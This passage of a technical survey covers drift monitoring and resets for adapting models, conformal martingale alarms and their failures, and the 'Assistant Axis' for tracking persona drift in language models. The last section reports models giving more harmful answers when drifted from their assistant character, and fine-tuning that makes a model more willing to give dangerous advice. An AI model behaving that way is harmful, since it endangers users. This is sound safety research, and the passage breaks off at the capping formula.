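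Suppose there are two classes and each batch has two images. If one image has logits of (4, 0) and the other has (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), p̂ is (0.5, 0.5) and C_t is −0.69. If both images have logits of (4, 0), p̂ is (0.98, 0.02) and C_t is −0.09. The average entropy of the individual predictions is 0.09 in both batches, so SAR's signal does not differ between them.

A high score could also mean that the batch really does contain mostly one class. ASR therefore compares each score with a running average of earlier ones:

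C̄_t = μC̄_{t−1} + (1 − μ)C_t

It resets the network as soon as C_t exceeds the running average, C̄_{t−1}. This average starts high and returns to its initial value after every reset to give the network time to adapt.

Because of its starting value, ASR works partly as a timer. Even if the network stays healthy, the running average falls towards the usual score until an ordinary fluctuation exceeds it and triggers a reset. With μ = 0.995, which Lim and colleagues use in one experiment, the gap between the average and the usual score halves about every 138 batches. The reset comes sooner if concentration rises.

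The second half of the method decides how much to reset. Errors in the labels a network learns from tend to corrupt the layers near the output first, so ASR restores layers from the output backwards. The share of layers it restores is

r_t = r₀ + λ(C_t − C̄_{t−1})

up to a maximum of 1. Here r₀ is the minimum share, and λ determines how quickly the share grows with the size of the deviation. For example, with r₀ = 0.4, λ = 1, a score of −0.9 and a running average of −1.0, the share is 0.5. In a network with 15 layers, ASR would then restore the last 8, rounding up from 7.5.

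ASR also tries to recover useful knowledge that the reset erased. It records which weights were important during earlier adaptation and adds a penalty that pulls them back towards their accumulated values. When the adapted and original networks' predictions differ on more images, the penalty is stronger and the running average changes more slowly, which tends to delay the next reset.

### How well the concentration score works

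On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the concentration score and ETA's accuracy. This is presumably the magnitude of a negative correlation, since a higher score should go with lower accuracy. The correlation alone does not show that the score gives early warning, because ETA collapses on this benchmark, and a signal that only separated the periods before and after collapse would also correlate strongly with accuracy.

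The accuracy results are better evidence. Lim and colleagues added ASR and RDumb's scheduled resets to the same adaptation methods, including ROID, which limits collapse by blending the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA with scheduled resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID alone | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
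| ROID with scheduled resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 44.12% on CCC-Hard is relative. Accuracy rose from 15.41% to 22.21%, or 6.8 percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than three quarters of the images. The gains over scheduled resets were 2 to 3 points at the easier levels and only 1 to 2 points on CCC-Hard with a vision transformer. The researchers chose ASR's settings on a small held-out part of CCC-Hard, which may have favoured ASR at that level.

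ASR's selective resets and its adaptive timing both seem to contribute. In a smaller test with ROID, the full method averaged 38.3% over the three levels. Restoring every layer at each reset lowered this to 35.4%, and replacing the adaptive timing with a fixed interval lowered it to 35.9%. However, the fixed interval was 20,000 rather than RDumb's 1,000, so this test does not compare ASR's timing with a well-chosen schedule.

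When the researchers varied how long each corruption in CCC-Hard lasted, ASR raised ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%, while scheduled resets lowered it to 16.0%.

The score is sensitive to how it is calculated. Averaging the probabilities instead of the logits reduced accuracy on CCC-Hard to 0.69%. Lim and colleagues explain that averaging logits gives more weight to confident predictions, which cause most of the harmful updates.

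Lowering ASR's threshold, so that the network reset more often when it was still adapting correctly, also improved accuracy. ASR's success is therefore only partly evidence that it detects collapse accurately. Interrupting updates from any one-sided batch seems to help, whether or not the network is about to collapse.

### RDumb++: a reset when entropy changes

*RDumb++* keeps RDumb's adaptation but replaces the schedule with a test for a sudden change in entropy:

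z_t = |H_t − μ_t| / σ_t

H_t is the current entropy, and μ_t and σ_t are running estimates of its mean and standard deviation. The best version restores all the adapted weights when z_t exceeds 2.5. Another version monitors how far the predicted class probabilities have moved from their running reference.

A change from fog to snow can therefore trigger a reset even if the weights are undamaged. ASR instead responds to concentrated predictions, a symptom of damaged weights. Resetting when the weather changes makes sense if adaptation to fog is useless in snow, but it may discard useful adaptation if the two conditions have much in common.

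On CCC-Medium, with one million images per run, the entropy trigger raised average accuracy from RDumb's 41.6% to 44.2%. The paper reports the gain as 2–3% in one place and 3–5% in another, but the averages in its table differ by 2.6 points. Most of the gain came from the fastest-changing streams, where accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, while on the slowest it rose by half a point.

Partial resets, which move every weight part of the way back to its original value, averaged 41.7%, barely better than RDumb. This is consistent with the ASR result, because ASR restores some layers completely and leaves the others alone. The paper tested RDumb++ on only one difficulty level, and raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.0 reduced the gain by 1.4 points, which is more than half of it.

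### The cost of a false alarm and a missed drift

A reset is so cheap that unnecessary ones do little harm. Retraining is different, because an operator pays for every false alarm. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) states the standard rule for this decision. If ρ is the probability that the model is out of date, an operator should retrain when

ρ > c_churn / (c_churn + c_wait)

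Here c_churn is the extra penalty for retraining a model that was fine, and c_wait is the extra penalty for leaving an outdated model in place.

Suppose retraining costs a hospital $10,000, mostly for labels, and a month with a drifted model costs $40,000 in extra errors. Retraining would have cost $10,000 anyway, so the net cost of waiting, c_wait, is $30,000. The hospital should retrain when the probability of harmful drift exceeds 10/(10 + 30) = 25%.

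If harmful drift affects a hospital's model in 5% of months and a monitor detects 90% of these cases, the probability that an alarm indicates drift depends on the false alarm rate. If the monitor raises false alarms in 5% of the other months, the probability is 49%, and retraining is the right response. If it raises them in 20% of those months, the probability is only 19%, and the hospital should not retrain on the alarm alone.

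The table gives each policy's expected monthly cost, assuming that retraining fully repairs the model. In the last row, the hospital first spends $1,000 on labels after each alarm, and these labels always show whether the drift is harmful.

| Policy | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Retrain every month | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Retrain after every alarm | $1,125 | $2,550 |
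| Check labels after an alarm, then retrain if needed | $743 | $885 |

With the worse monitor, retraining after every alarm costs more than having no monitor, but using the alarms to decide when to buy labels makes even that monitor worthwhile.

### Controllers that choose among several actions

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to a set of corrections. Its controller, Drift2Act, combines three signals: the MMD between old and new representations, the change in prediction entropy, and the change in calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on the labels that have arrived. It uses these to estimate the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and a shift confined to a subgroup.

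Each action has a fixed cost. Recalibration costs 0.2 units, passing cases to a person 0.3, test-time adaptation 1, returning to an earlier model 1.5 and retraining 12. A label costs 0.05, so one retraining costs as much as 240 labels. The controller scores an action by its expected benefit under each type of drift, weighted by the probability of that type, minus its cost and a penalty for risk.

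For example, suppose adaptation has a benefit of 5 under covariate shift and does 2 units of harm under concept shift, while requesting 40 labels has a benefit of 1 under covariate shift and 8 under concept shift. We ignore the penalty, and subtract 1 from the score for adaptation and 2 from the score for requesting labels. If the probability is 80% for covariate shift and 20% for concept shift, adaptation scores 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 2.6 and requesting labels scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 0.4. If the probabilities are reversed, adaptation scores −1.6 and requesting labels scores 4.6.

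For safety, the controller labels a random sample of recent cases instead of relying on unlabelled signals. From these labels, it calculates an upper bound on the current error rate that stays valid even when checked repeatedly. While the bound is at most 20%, the controller may choose only among the actions that need few resources. Above 20%, it passes cases to a person and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model.

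Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tumour slides from a sequence of hospitals. All the methods in the table used the same signals.

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt continually | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the error bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

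The comparison isolates the benefit of acting well on a given set of signals. The methods ranked similarly on two other streams. The labelled checks eliminated the last seven violations and added 5.9 units of cost. The main weakness is that the researchers set the costs themselves, so a hospital with expensive labels or cheap retraining might get a different ranking. The controller can also avoid violations by passing cases to people, but the main results do not include the share it passed on.

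### Asking a person about flagged inputs

Random samples are good for estimating an error rate, but they contain few examples of anything rare. In Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger's *Into the Unknown* (2020), a hidden-layer monitor chooses which inputs a person should label. It groups the training activations of each class into clusters, as the box monitors do, and measures the distance of a new image's activations p from a cluster's centre c:

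d = max over i of |c_i − p_i| / r_i

where r_i is half the width of the cluster's box for unit i. With a centre of (2, 5), half-widths of (1, 2) and activations of (3.5, 6), the two terms are 1.5 and 0.5, so d is 1.5. The initial threshold is 1, so the monitor asks a person for the label.

If the label shows that the network was right, the monitor's warning counts as wrong, and the monitor raises its threshold when too many of its warnings are wrong. If the image belongs to a new class, it is added to a collection with its label. Once the collection is large enough, a copy of the network is trained to recognize the class, and the monitor is rebuilt for that copy.

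Lukina and colleagues started with networks trained on about half of the classes in each of five datasets. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 3,000 questions, 81% of the hidden-layer monitor's warnings were correct, compared with 71% for a monitor based on the maximum probability and 48% for random questions. The hidden-layer monitor had the highest share of correct warnings on four of the datasets, but on traffic signs the maximum-probability monitor did better, with 75% against 67%.

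New classes were extremely common in this experiment. If a monitor's warnings are correct 81% of the time when half of the images are from new classes, they would be correct only about 4% of the time if 1% were. A network adapted using a few selected examples reached 97% accuracy on digits but only 54% on CIFAR-10, where a network fully trained on all the classes reached 79%.

### When retraining pays

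An alarm is useful for timing retraining only if the need to retrain is hard to predict. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts a cost for retraining and a staleness cost for keeping an old model. Suppose retraining costs 50 units, and staleness costs nothing in the first week and one unit more in each later week. Retraining every ten weeks then gives the lowest average cost, (50 + 45)/10 = 9.5 units a week, and the operator can follow that schedule without a monitor. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) handles less regular decline by forecasting the model's future performance and weighing it against the cost of retraining.

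*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a regular schedule with retraining when an alarm fired, in 3,933 runs on simulated data, network intrusions and loan defaults. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took time to train and deploy. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, the regular schedule beat both alarms tested under abrupt and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on the simulated data. The alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

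The two alarms failed for different reasons. One responded to a high error rate and used up most of its budget on random fluctuations before the drift began. The other, ADWIN, which compares error rates on older and newer data, often missed gradual drift. When the model learned from every labelled example as it arrived, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice.

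These results apply to a linear classifier with immediate labels, and both alarms used those labels rather than internal signals. Even so, a hidden-layer monitor should at least do better than a schedule. Dasari also rejected a set of card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly but accuracy had not consistently fallen. An input monitor would have raised an alarm there for no benefit.

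Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious view of controllers with several actions in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. Their system retrains only if a detector signals drift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. If there are signs of drift but another condition isn't met, it alerts a person. Each new model first goes through a trial, and the system returns to the old model if the new one does worse.

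The researchers stated in advance that they expected this system to match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but results on 13 data streams did not support this. When the retraining cost was low, policies that retrained often did better, and at the lowest costs, removing the trial improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher costs, the system beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. It retrained before the true start of drift only an eighth to a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy, but on most of the streams with simulated drift, the accuracy lost through this caution outweighed the savings.

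## Alarms with a bounded false-alarm rate, and when the bound fails

An alarm that triggers retraining has to keep its false-alarm rate low for as long as the model is in use, and ordinary tests cannot do this. A monitor that tests an independent batch every hour at the 5% level has a 99.98% chance of at least one false alarm within a week. A Bonferroni correction helps only if the operator fixes the number of tests in advance. For a year of hourly tests, it would require a p-value below about 0.000006 to raise an alarm. Rerunning the test on all the data collected so far delays false alarms but doesn't prevent them, because chance fluctuations eventually cross any fixed significance level.

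### Betting against "no change"

A test martingale replaces the repeated tests with a running amount of imaginary money. The wealth starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

0.5 × p^(−0.5)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and one of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the first three p-values are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, the wealth reaches 5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 31.25. For a 5% false-alarm rate the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so the monitor raises an alarm at the third p-value.

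The bet is fair because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed, and the average of 0.5 × p^(−0.5) over that range is exactly 1. The same holds for εp^(ε−1) with any ε between 0 and 1. Each bet has an average payoff of 1 whatever happened before, so the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the monitor runs. Ville's inequality follows:

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

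A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and plays a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average wealth at stopping cannot exceed 1. That average is at least 20q, where q is the probability of reaching 20, so q is at most 5%. The same bound on false alarms holds for the monitor's whole life, even if the operator checks the monitor after every image. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package for such monitors and gives the example of a threshold of 100 for a 1% rate.

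The p-values usually come from ranks. The monitor calculates a score for each image, such as the entropy of the prediction or the distance of the network's activations from a class average, and compares it with earlier scores. If 3 of 99 earlier scores are higher than the new one, the conformal p-value is (3 + u)/100, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

These p-values are independent and evenly spread if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but successive video frames usually are not, because each resembles the one before. With such data, the wealth can grow even when the data has not lastingly changed, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

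Even when the inequality applies, it limits only false alarms. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that p-values can stay evenly spread after a drastic change, and then no bet on them can detect it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 martingales on a simulated label shift early in deployment. Only a small fraction detected the shift, although accuracy had fallen by more than 10%.

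### The reference set and the timing of the shift

One reason a detector can miss an early shift is that the new scores join the reference set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that the new scores soon make up much of the set, so later scores look ordinary. Suppose there are 100 old scores and every score after the shift is higher than all of them. The first shifted score has a p-value below 0.01. After 100 shifted scores, a typical p-value is about 0.25, so evidence builds up much more slowly.

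A fixed reference set avoids this but can cause false alarms in another way. If its scores happen to be slightly low, new scores will keep looking high by comparison, and a betting strategy can learn to win bets on that difference even without drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one fixed set and states that its false-alarm rates were measured on test streams, with no proof that Ville's inequality applies.

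*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on an earlier method that allows for errors in the ranks by deducting an amount from the payoff of every bet. With 1,000 reference scores, the error in any rank is at most 0.043 with 95% confidence. The deduction cancels the profit from an error of that size, so the wealth grows systematically only if the average rank differs from 0.5 by more than the deduction. With a 5% betting threshold, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%, because there is also up to a 5% chance that the reference set produces rank errors larger than 0.043.

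Their main concern is a shift that arrives late. Under the 0.5 bet, typical wealth falls by about 18% per image when nothing has changed. The average stays at 1 only because of rare large wins. After 100 quiet images, typical wealth is about four billionths of its starting value. The monitor would then need 14 p-values of 0.01 to reach 20, while a new monitor would need two.

Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many bettors with different start times. Each keeps its share in cash until it starts, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. But a bettor with only 1/10,000 of the wealth must multiply its money by 200,000 instead of 20, which takes about four times as long at the same growth rate.

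In their experiments on synthetic data and corrupted ImageNet photographs, this method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged samples. Its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the number of samples before the shift, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a lifetime guarantee can avoid such growth for every possible shift time. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead control the average run length, which is the expected time until a false alarm.

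### Adapting until the entropies match

The same kind of bet can also steer a correction. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, bet on the entropy of the network's outputs and adapt the network until the entropies have the same distribution as on source data. Their method, POEM, handles each image as follows:

1. Find the share u of held-out source entropies that lie at or below the new image's entropy. Without drift, u is evenly spread between 0 and 1.
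2. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The method sets ε, between −2 and 2, from earlier images. A positive ε bets on unusually high entropy.
3. Calculate the rank Q(u) = εu²/2 + (1 − ε/2)u, and look up the source entropy at that rank. This is the target.
4. Adjust the learned scale and shift in the normalisation layers to reduce half the squared difference between the image's entropy and the target.

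Suppose recent predictions have been unusually uncertain, so ε is 1, and the new image has u = 0.8. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.3. Q(u) is 0.32 + 0.40 = 0.72, so the target is the 72nd percentile of the source entropies instead of the 80th. The update therefore makes the network slightly more confident. If recent entropies have been too low, with ε = −1 and u = 0.2, Q(u) is 0.28 and the update makes the network less confident. Tent would push for more confidence in both cases. When nothing has changed, ε and the update both stay near 0.

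Bar and colleagues tested POEM one image at a time on ImageNet photographs with the strongest corruptions. Their full version also skips images with high-entropy predictions and gives more weight to images with confident predictions. The table gives average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 with group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.65% | 31.44% |
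| Tent | 62.21% | 25.46% |
| SAR | 64.03% | 36.01% |
| EATA | 64.14% | 38.63% |
| POEM | 67.36% | 38.90% |

POEM's lead over EATA is 3.2 points on the transformer but only 0.3 on the ResNet. On uncorrupted photographs, every method kept roughly the original accuracy, and POEM changed the network's weights and calibration very little. On long streams, it performed about as well as strong competitors.

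These results concern accuracy, which the martingale does not guarantee. If a class that is hard to recognise becomes more common, the average entropy rises and POEM may adapt a network that was working properly, a weakness under label shift that Bar and colleagues acknowledge. Adaptation also slows the growth of the wealth, so slow growth could mean that the data have returned to normal or only that the network's entropies now look normal. Bar and colleagues suggest using the wealth to decide when to reset the network, a decision that SAR and ASR make without a statistical guarantee.

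### A bound on the error of an adapting network

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, test for a rise in error instead of a change in entropy. Their tool is a confidence sequence, a range that is updated as data arrive and contains the true value at every moment with a stated probability. An ordinary 95% confidence interval offers this only for a single moment chosen in advance. The monitor raises an alarm when

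L > U + tolerance

where L is the lower limit for the average error since deployment and U is the upper limit for the error on source data. If U is 24% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once L exceeds 29%.

With labels, the monitor can calculate L from the observed errors, even if the network changes after every batch. Without labels, Schirmer and colleagues use one minus the maximum class probability as a proxy for error. The monitor flags an image if this proxy is above a threshold, and then uses the bound

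error rate ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but correct on source data

Suppose the monitor flags 40% of the new images, and 6% of all source images were flagged even though the network classified them correctly. The error rate on the new images is then at least 34%. Subtracting, say, 3 points for sampling error gives L = 31%, and the alarm goes off.

The monitor sets its threshold using 1,000 labelled source images and resets it for each adapted version of the network. A fixed threshold would fail with Tent, which keeps lowering the network's uncertainty. The approach extends the work of Amoukou and colleagues but needs no separately trained error estimator.

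The bound depends on one key assumption about average shares:

flagged but correct now ≤ flagged but correct on source + unflagged but wrong now

A new scanner might violate the assumption by making the network less confident without making its predictions wrong. If 20% of new images are flagged but correct and 2% are unflagged but wrong, the left side is 20% and the right side is 6% + 2% = 8%. The bound then overstates the error by 12 points and may cause a false alarm. Confident mistakes make the bound understate the error. If 40% of the images are wrong but unflagged and the monitor flags only 8%, the assumption holds, but the bound is just 2% and no alarm follows. The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption, which the operator cannot check without labels for the new data.

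Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. They set the total false-alarm level at 20%, which is much looser than the usual 5%.

| Stream | True error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Within the tolerance | None |
| ImageNet with the strongest noise | Far above it | Within 25 batches of 32 images |
| School portraits from 1970 to 2013, after training on 1930 to 1969 | Above it | Yes |
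| Satellite images from later years | Rising, but within it | None |

As noise gradually increased, the limit calculated without labels stayed close to the limit calculated with them. The key assumption held most of the time for adapted networks. It failed throughout the strongest noise when the network was not adapted, because the threshold then stayed fixed. This version is therefore a poor choice for a frozen model.

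The monitor also detected collapse. With a learning rate of 0.1, Tent soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. A collapsed network is usually confident, but choosing the threshold again probably keeps that confidence from hiding the failure. The collapsed network also misclassifies nearly all the labelled source images, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

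The confidence proxy failed for two methods that adapt only the last layer, T3A and STAD. They normalise the vector that represents each class, which leaves little variation in confidence between images. Replacing this output signal with a hidden-layer signal, the distance from an image's features to the nearest class vector, gave a tighter bound under severe noise.

Late failures are harder to detect because the monitor averages the error over its whole history. Suppose the error is 20% for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 50%. Even if every error were measured exactly, the average would take about 4,300 more batches to pass 29%. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where a late alarm does more harm than a false one, and suggest controlling the average run length there.

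### Allowing for a mild covariate shift

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm when the patient population becomes younger, even if the model predicts well for younger patients. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids many such alarms by weighting the old scores. If half of the reference patients were under 40 and the share rises to 80%, each younger patient gets a weight of 1.6 and each older one a weight of 0.4.

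Suppose 10% of the younger reference patients and 30% of the older ones had larger prediction errors than a new patient. The ordinary p-value is then about 20%, and the weighted p-value is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If the weights are right and the relation between input and label has not changed, the weighted p-values stay evenly spread and the wealth does not tend to grow.

The main martingale in WATCH uses prediction errors, so it needs labels. A second martingale uses only the inputs and determines when the weighting should start. A domain classifier then provides the weights. The two martingales together suggest a cause:

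| Input martingale | Error martingale | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for weighting |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is not certain, because the input martingale may have missed a shift or the estimated weights may be poor.

Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift into medical-spending records after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Only the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm; the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10, the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold when some images were slightly brighter, but raised an alarm when most images had the strongest change in brightness.

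For concept shifts in three datasets, the weighted martingale's average detection delay was between 116 and 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Ordinary martingales were about as fast. The comparison with Podkopaev and Ramdas is uneven, though, because a martingale can respond to any change in the ranks of the errors, not only a harmful one.

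The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent but omitted a necessary condition. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem requires that the order of earlier observations provide no further information about the next one once the set of earlier observations is known. They report that this condition holds for the shifts in their experiments, so those results remain valid.

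### When the monitor and the adapter share their scores

The order of live data often does matter. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Premise Is the Problem* with three pre-trained forecasting models and five public datasets, two of electrical transformer temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. At every step, a model forecasts the next 96 values. A Kalman filter, used as an adapter, then rescales and shifts the forecasts based on recent errors.

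Each forecast's score is the sum, over its 96 values, of the squared error divided by the expected variance. The same scores update the adapter and feed a martingale that mixes 19 bets of the form εp^(ε−1), with an alarm threshold of 20. After an alarm, the adapter learns faster for the next 50 steps.

On the unaltered records, the martingale raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. This version had no strict guarantee on false alarms, because it compared scores only with a recent window and reset its wealth after each alarm. Han and colleagues therefore replayed saved scores through the textbook version, which crossed the threshold in all 180 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most nine runs would have crossed it on average.

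Real records may contain real drift, so these counts do not prove that the alarms were false. The researchers suspected that the alarms came from overlap between forecasts, since two successive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their target values. If forecasts covered only three steps and the squared errors over time were 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1, the successive sums would be 3, 11, 11, 11 and 3, so one large error would raise three scores. With 96 steps, it raises 96 scores in a row, and the martingale counts each as new evidence.

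A simulation without drift isolated this effect. Each setting had 60 runs of 20,000 steps, and the scoring formula used the true mean and noise level. When every forecast had fresh label noise, the textbook martingale crossed the threshold in 2 or 3 of the 60 runs, depending on the random numbers used to break ties. When successive forecasts reused the overlapping labels, it crossed in 58 or 59. With the adapter learning, it crossed in 1 or 2 runs with fresh noise and 54 or 55 with overlapping labels.

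Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the bound when the scoring formula uses the true values, but the proof does not cover a learning adapter or real records. On the real records, runs of consecutive scores crossed the threshold in 63% to 67% of cases, while runs of the same number of scores spaced 96 steps apart crossed it in 3% to 4%. The crossings also had causes other than overlap. When the researchers scored one forecast step at a time, so that no labels overlapped, the martingale still crossed the threshold in 21 to 90 of 90 runs, depending on the step.

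The choice of bet also matters. The 0.5 bet on its own crossed the alarm threshold in 43 of 90 runs on real records. A bet with ε = 0.1 crossed it in only 5, close to the 4.5 that a valid test would allow. But its wealth had fallen so far that it could hardly have recovered in time to detect a real change, so a low alarm count is not good evidence that a monitor works.

The response to an alarm could do more harm than the original disturbance. After a three-step disturbance in the weather record, the adapter's errors grew out of control with two of the three forecasting models. Of 450 runs with immediate feedback, most with artificially corrupted labels, 60 ended with errors growing out of control. Removing the part of the response that quadrupled the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty reduced that number to 1.

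Adaptation also hid lasting changes from the monitor. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps, while the frozen model's scores remained 14 to 17 times their usual level through step 2,000. Within 960 steps, a detector that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs and in none of the matching runs without the change. The same detector raised no alarms when it used the adapter's errors.

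The adapter improved forecasts overall for 12 of 15 combinations of model and record when it immediately received all 96 true values, but in a real deployment those values still lie in the future. This weakens the argument that the monitor was right to stay quiet because the adapter had dealt with the change.

Han and colleagues also tested two forms of feedback that a deployed system could use. In one, the adapter waited 96 steps for each complete set of labels. In the other, it matched each new value with the earlier forecasts of that value. The adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons, with median errors 60% higher under the first form and 34% higher under the second. Another adapter, ORCA, improved all 12 combinations outside the weather record, so these results don't show that adapting forecasts fails in general.

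### From forecast errors to hidden activations

The scores in these experiments are forecast errors, which require labels, rather than hidden activations, but activations can have the same overlap problem. For example, if a network runs every hour on a patient's last 96 hourly heart-rate readings, each input shares 95 readings with the previous one. Successive activations will usually be dependent even if nothing about the patient has changed. Keeping only non-overlapping inputs would leave one score every four days. X-rays of different patients don't overlap in this way, although a shared scanner fault could still make successive images alike.

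Adaptation could hide changes in activations too. New normalisation statistics and POEM both move the signals they use back towards their source values, so a monitor that measures those signals after the correction may miss a lasting shift. Running a frozen copy of the network alongside the adapted one preserves the signal, but this requires a second forward pass for each image. The 29 losses do not carry over to image classifiers in the same way, because those classifiers often gained accuracy from adaptation on corrupted photographs.

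Before relying on an alarm, an operator can check whether its scores depend on one another. The operator replays scores from a period when labels confirmed that accuracy was stable, first in their original order and then shuffled many times. If the alarm goes off in the original order but rarely after shuffling, the cause is either dependence between scores or harmless drift, and retraining would waste money in either case.

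## Experiments on drift inside language models

Drift in a language model can be a change in the text that people send, in the model's behaviour during a conversation, or in the model itself. The first two can happen while the weights stay fixed, for example when users start to send misspelled questions or speech transcripts, or when an emotional conversation changes the model's behaviour within a few messages. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes the weights and can leave the model with different dispositions, such as a greater willingness to give dangerous advice. To monitor behaviour and dispositions, researchers mostly use directions in the model's activations.

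### Directions and projections

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens, and each layer represents each token as a vector of activations. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not. They average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. The projection of a new activation h onto this direction v is h·v, a number that a monitor can track.

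Suppose a layer has two units. Their average activations are (5, 3) when the model acts as a helpful assistant and (2, −1) when it plays other characters. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 for the assistant average and 0.4 for the other characters' average. If a later response has activations of (4, 1), its projection is 3.2, so the model has moved almost halfway towards the other characters.

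The projection discards everything else about the activations. A response at (8, −2) also has a projection of 3.2, although it is far from both averages. The direction can also reflect incidental differences between the two groups, such as a more formal style in one of them.

### How the Assistant Axis was built

Chat models normally play a helpful character, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call the Assistant. They looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from this character, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

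1. Write five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Ask the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
2. Use another language model to discard responses that do not play the role, and average the middle-layer activations over the remaining ones.
3. Collect and average responses to the same questions from the model acting as itself.
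4. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the model's default average.

The researchers also looked for the main direction of variation among the roles without using the default responses. In all three models, it ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like consultants and reviewers. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean the same direction. The axis therefore reflects variation among the roles themselves, not just the subtraction used to compute it. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end also made the models more likely to claim a human name or life story.

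### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience were among the strongest triggers of this drift, while practical questions kept the model near its default.

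A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous response. In Tent's collapse, by contrast, errors build up in the weights. In one conversation, a model that had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker returned to its normal range after several ordinary requests for explanations.

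Distance from the Assistant is a warning sign, but it does not measure harm. When the researchers assigned a role and then asked a harmful question, the projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers, with a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

To correct the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection τ and apply this rule at every token:

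h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

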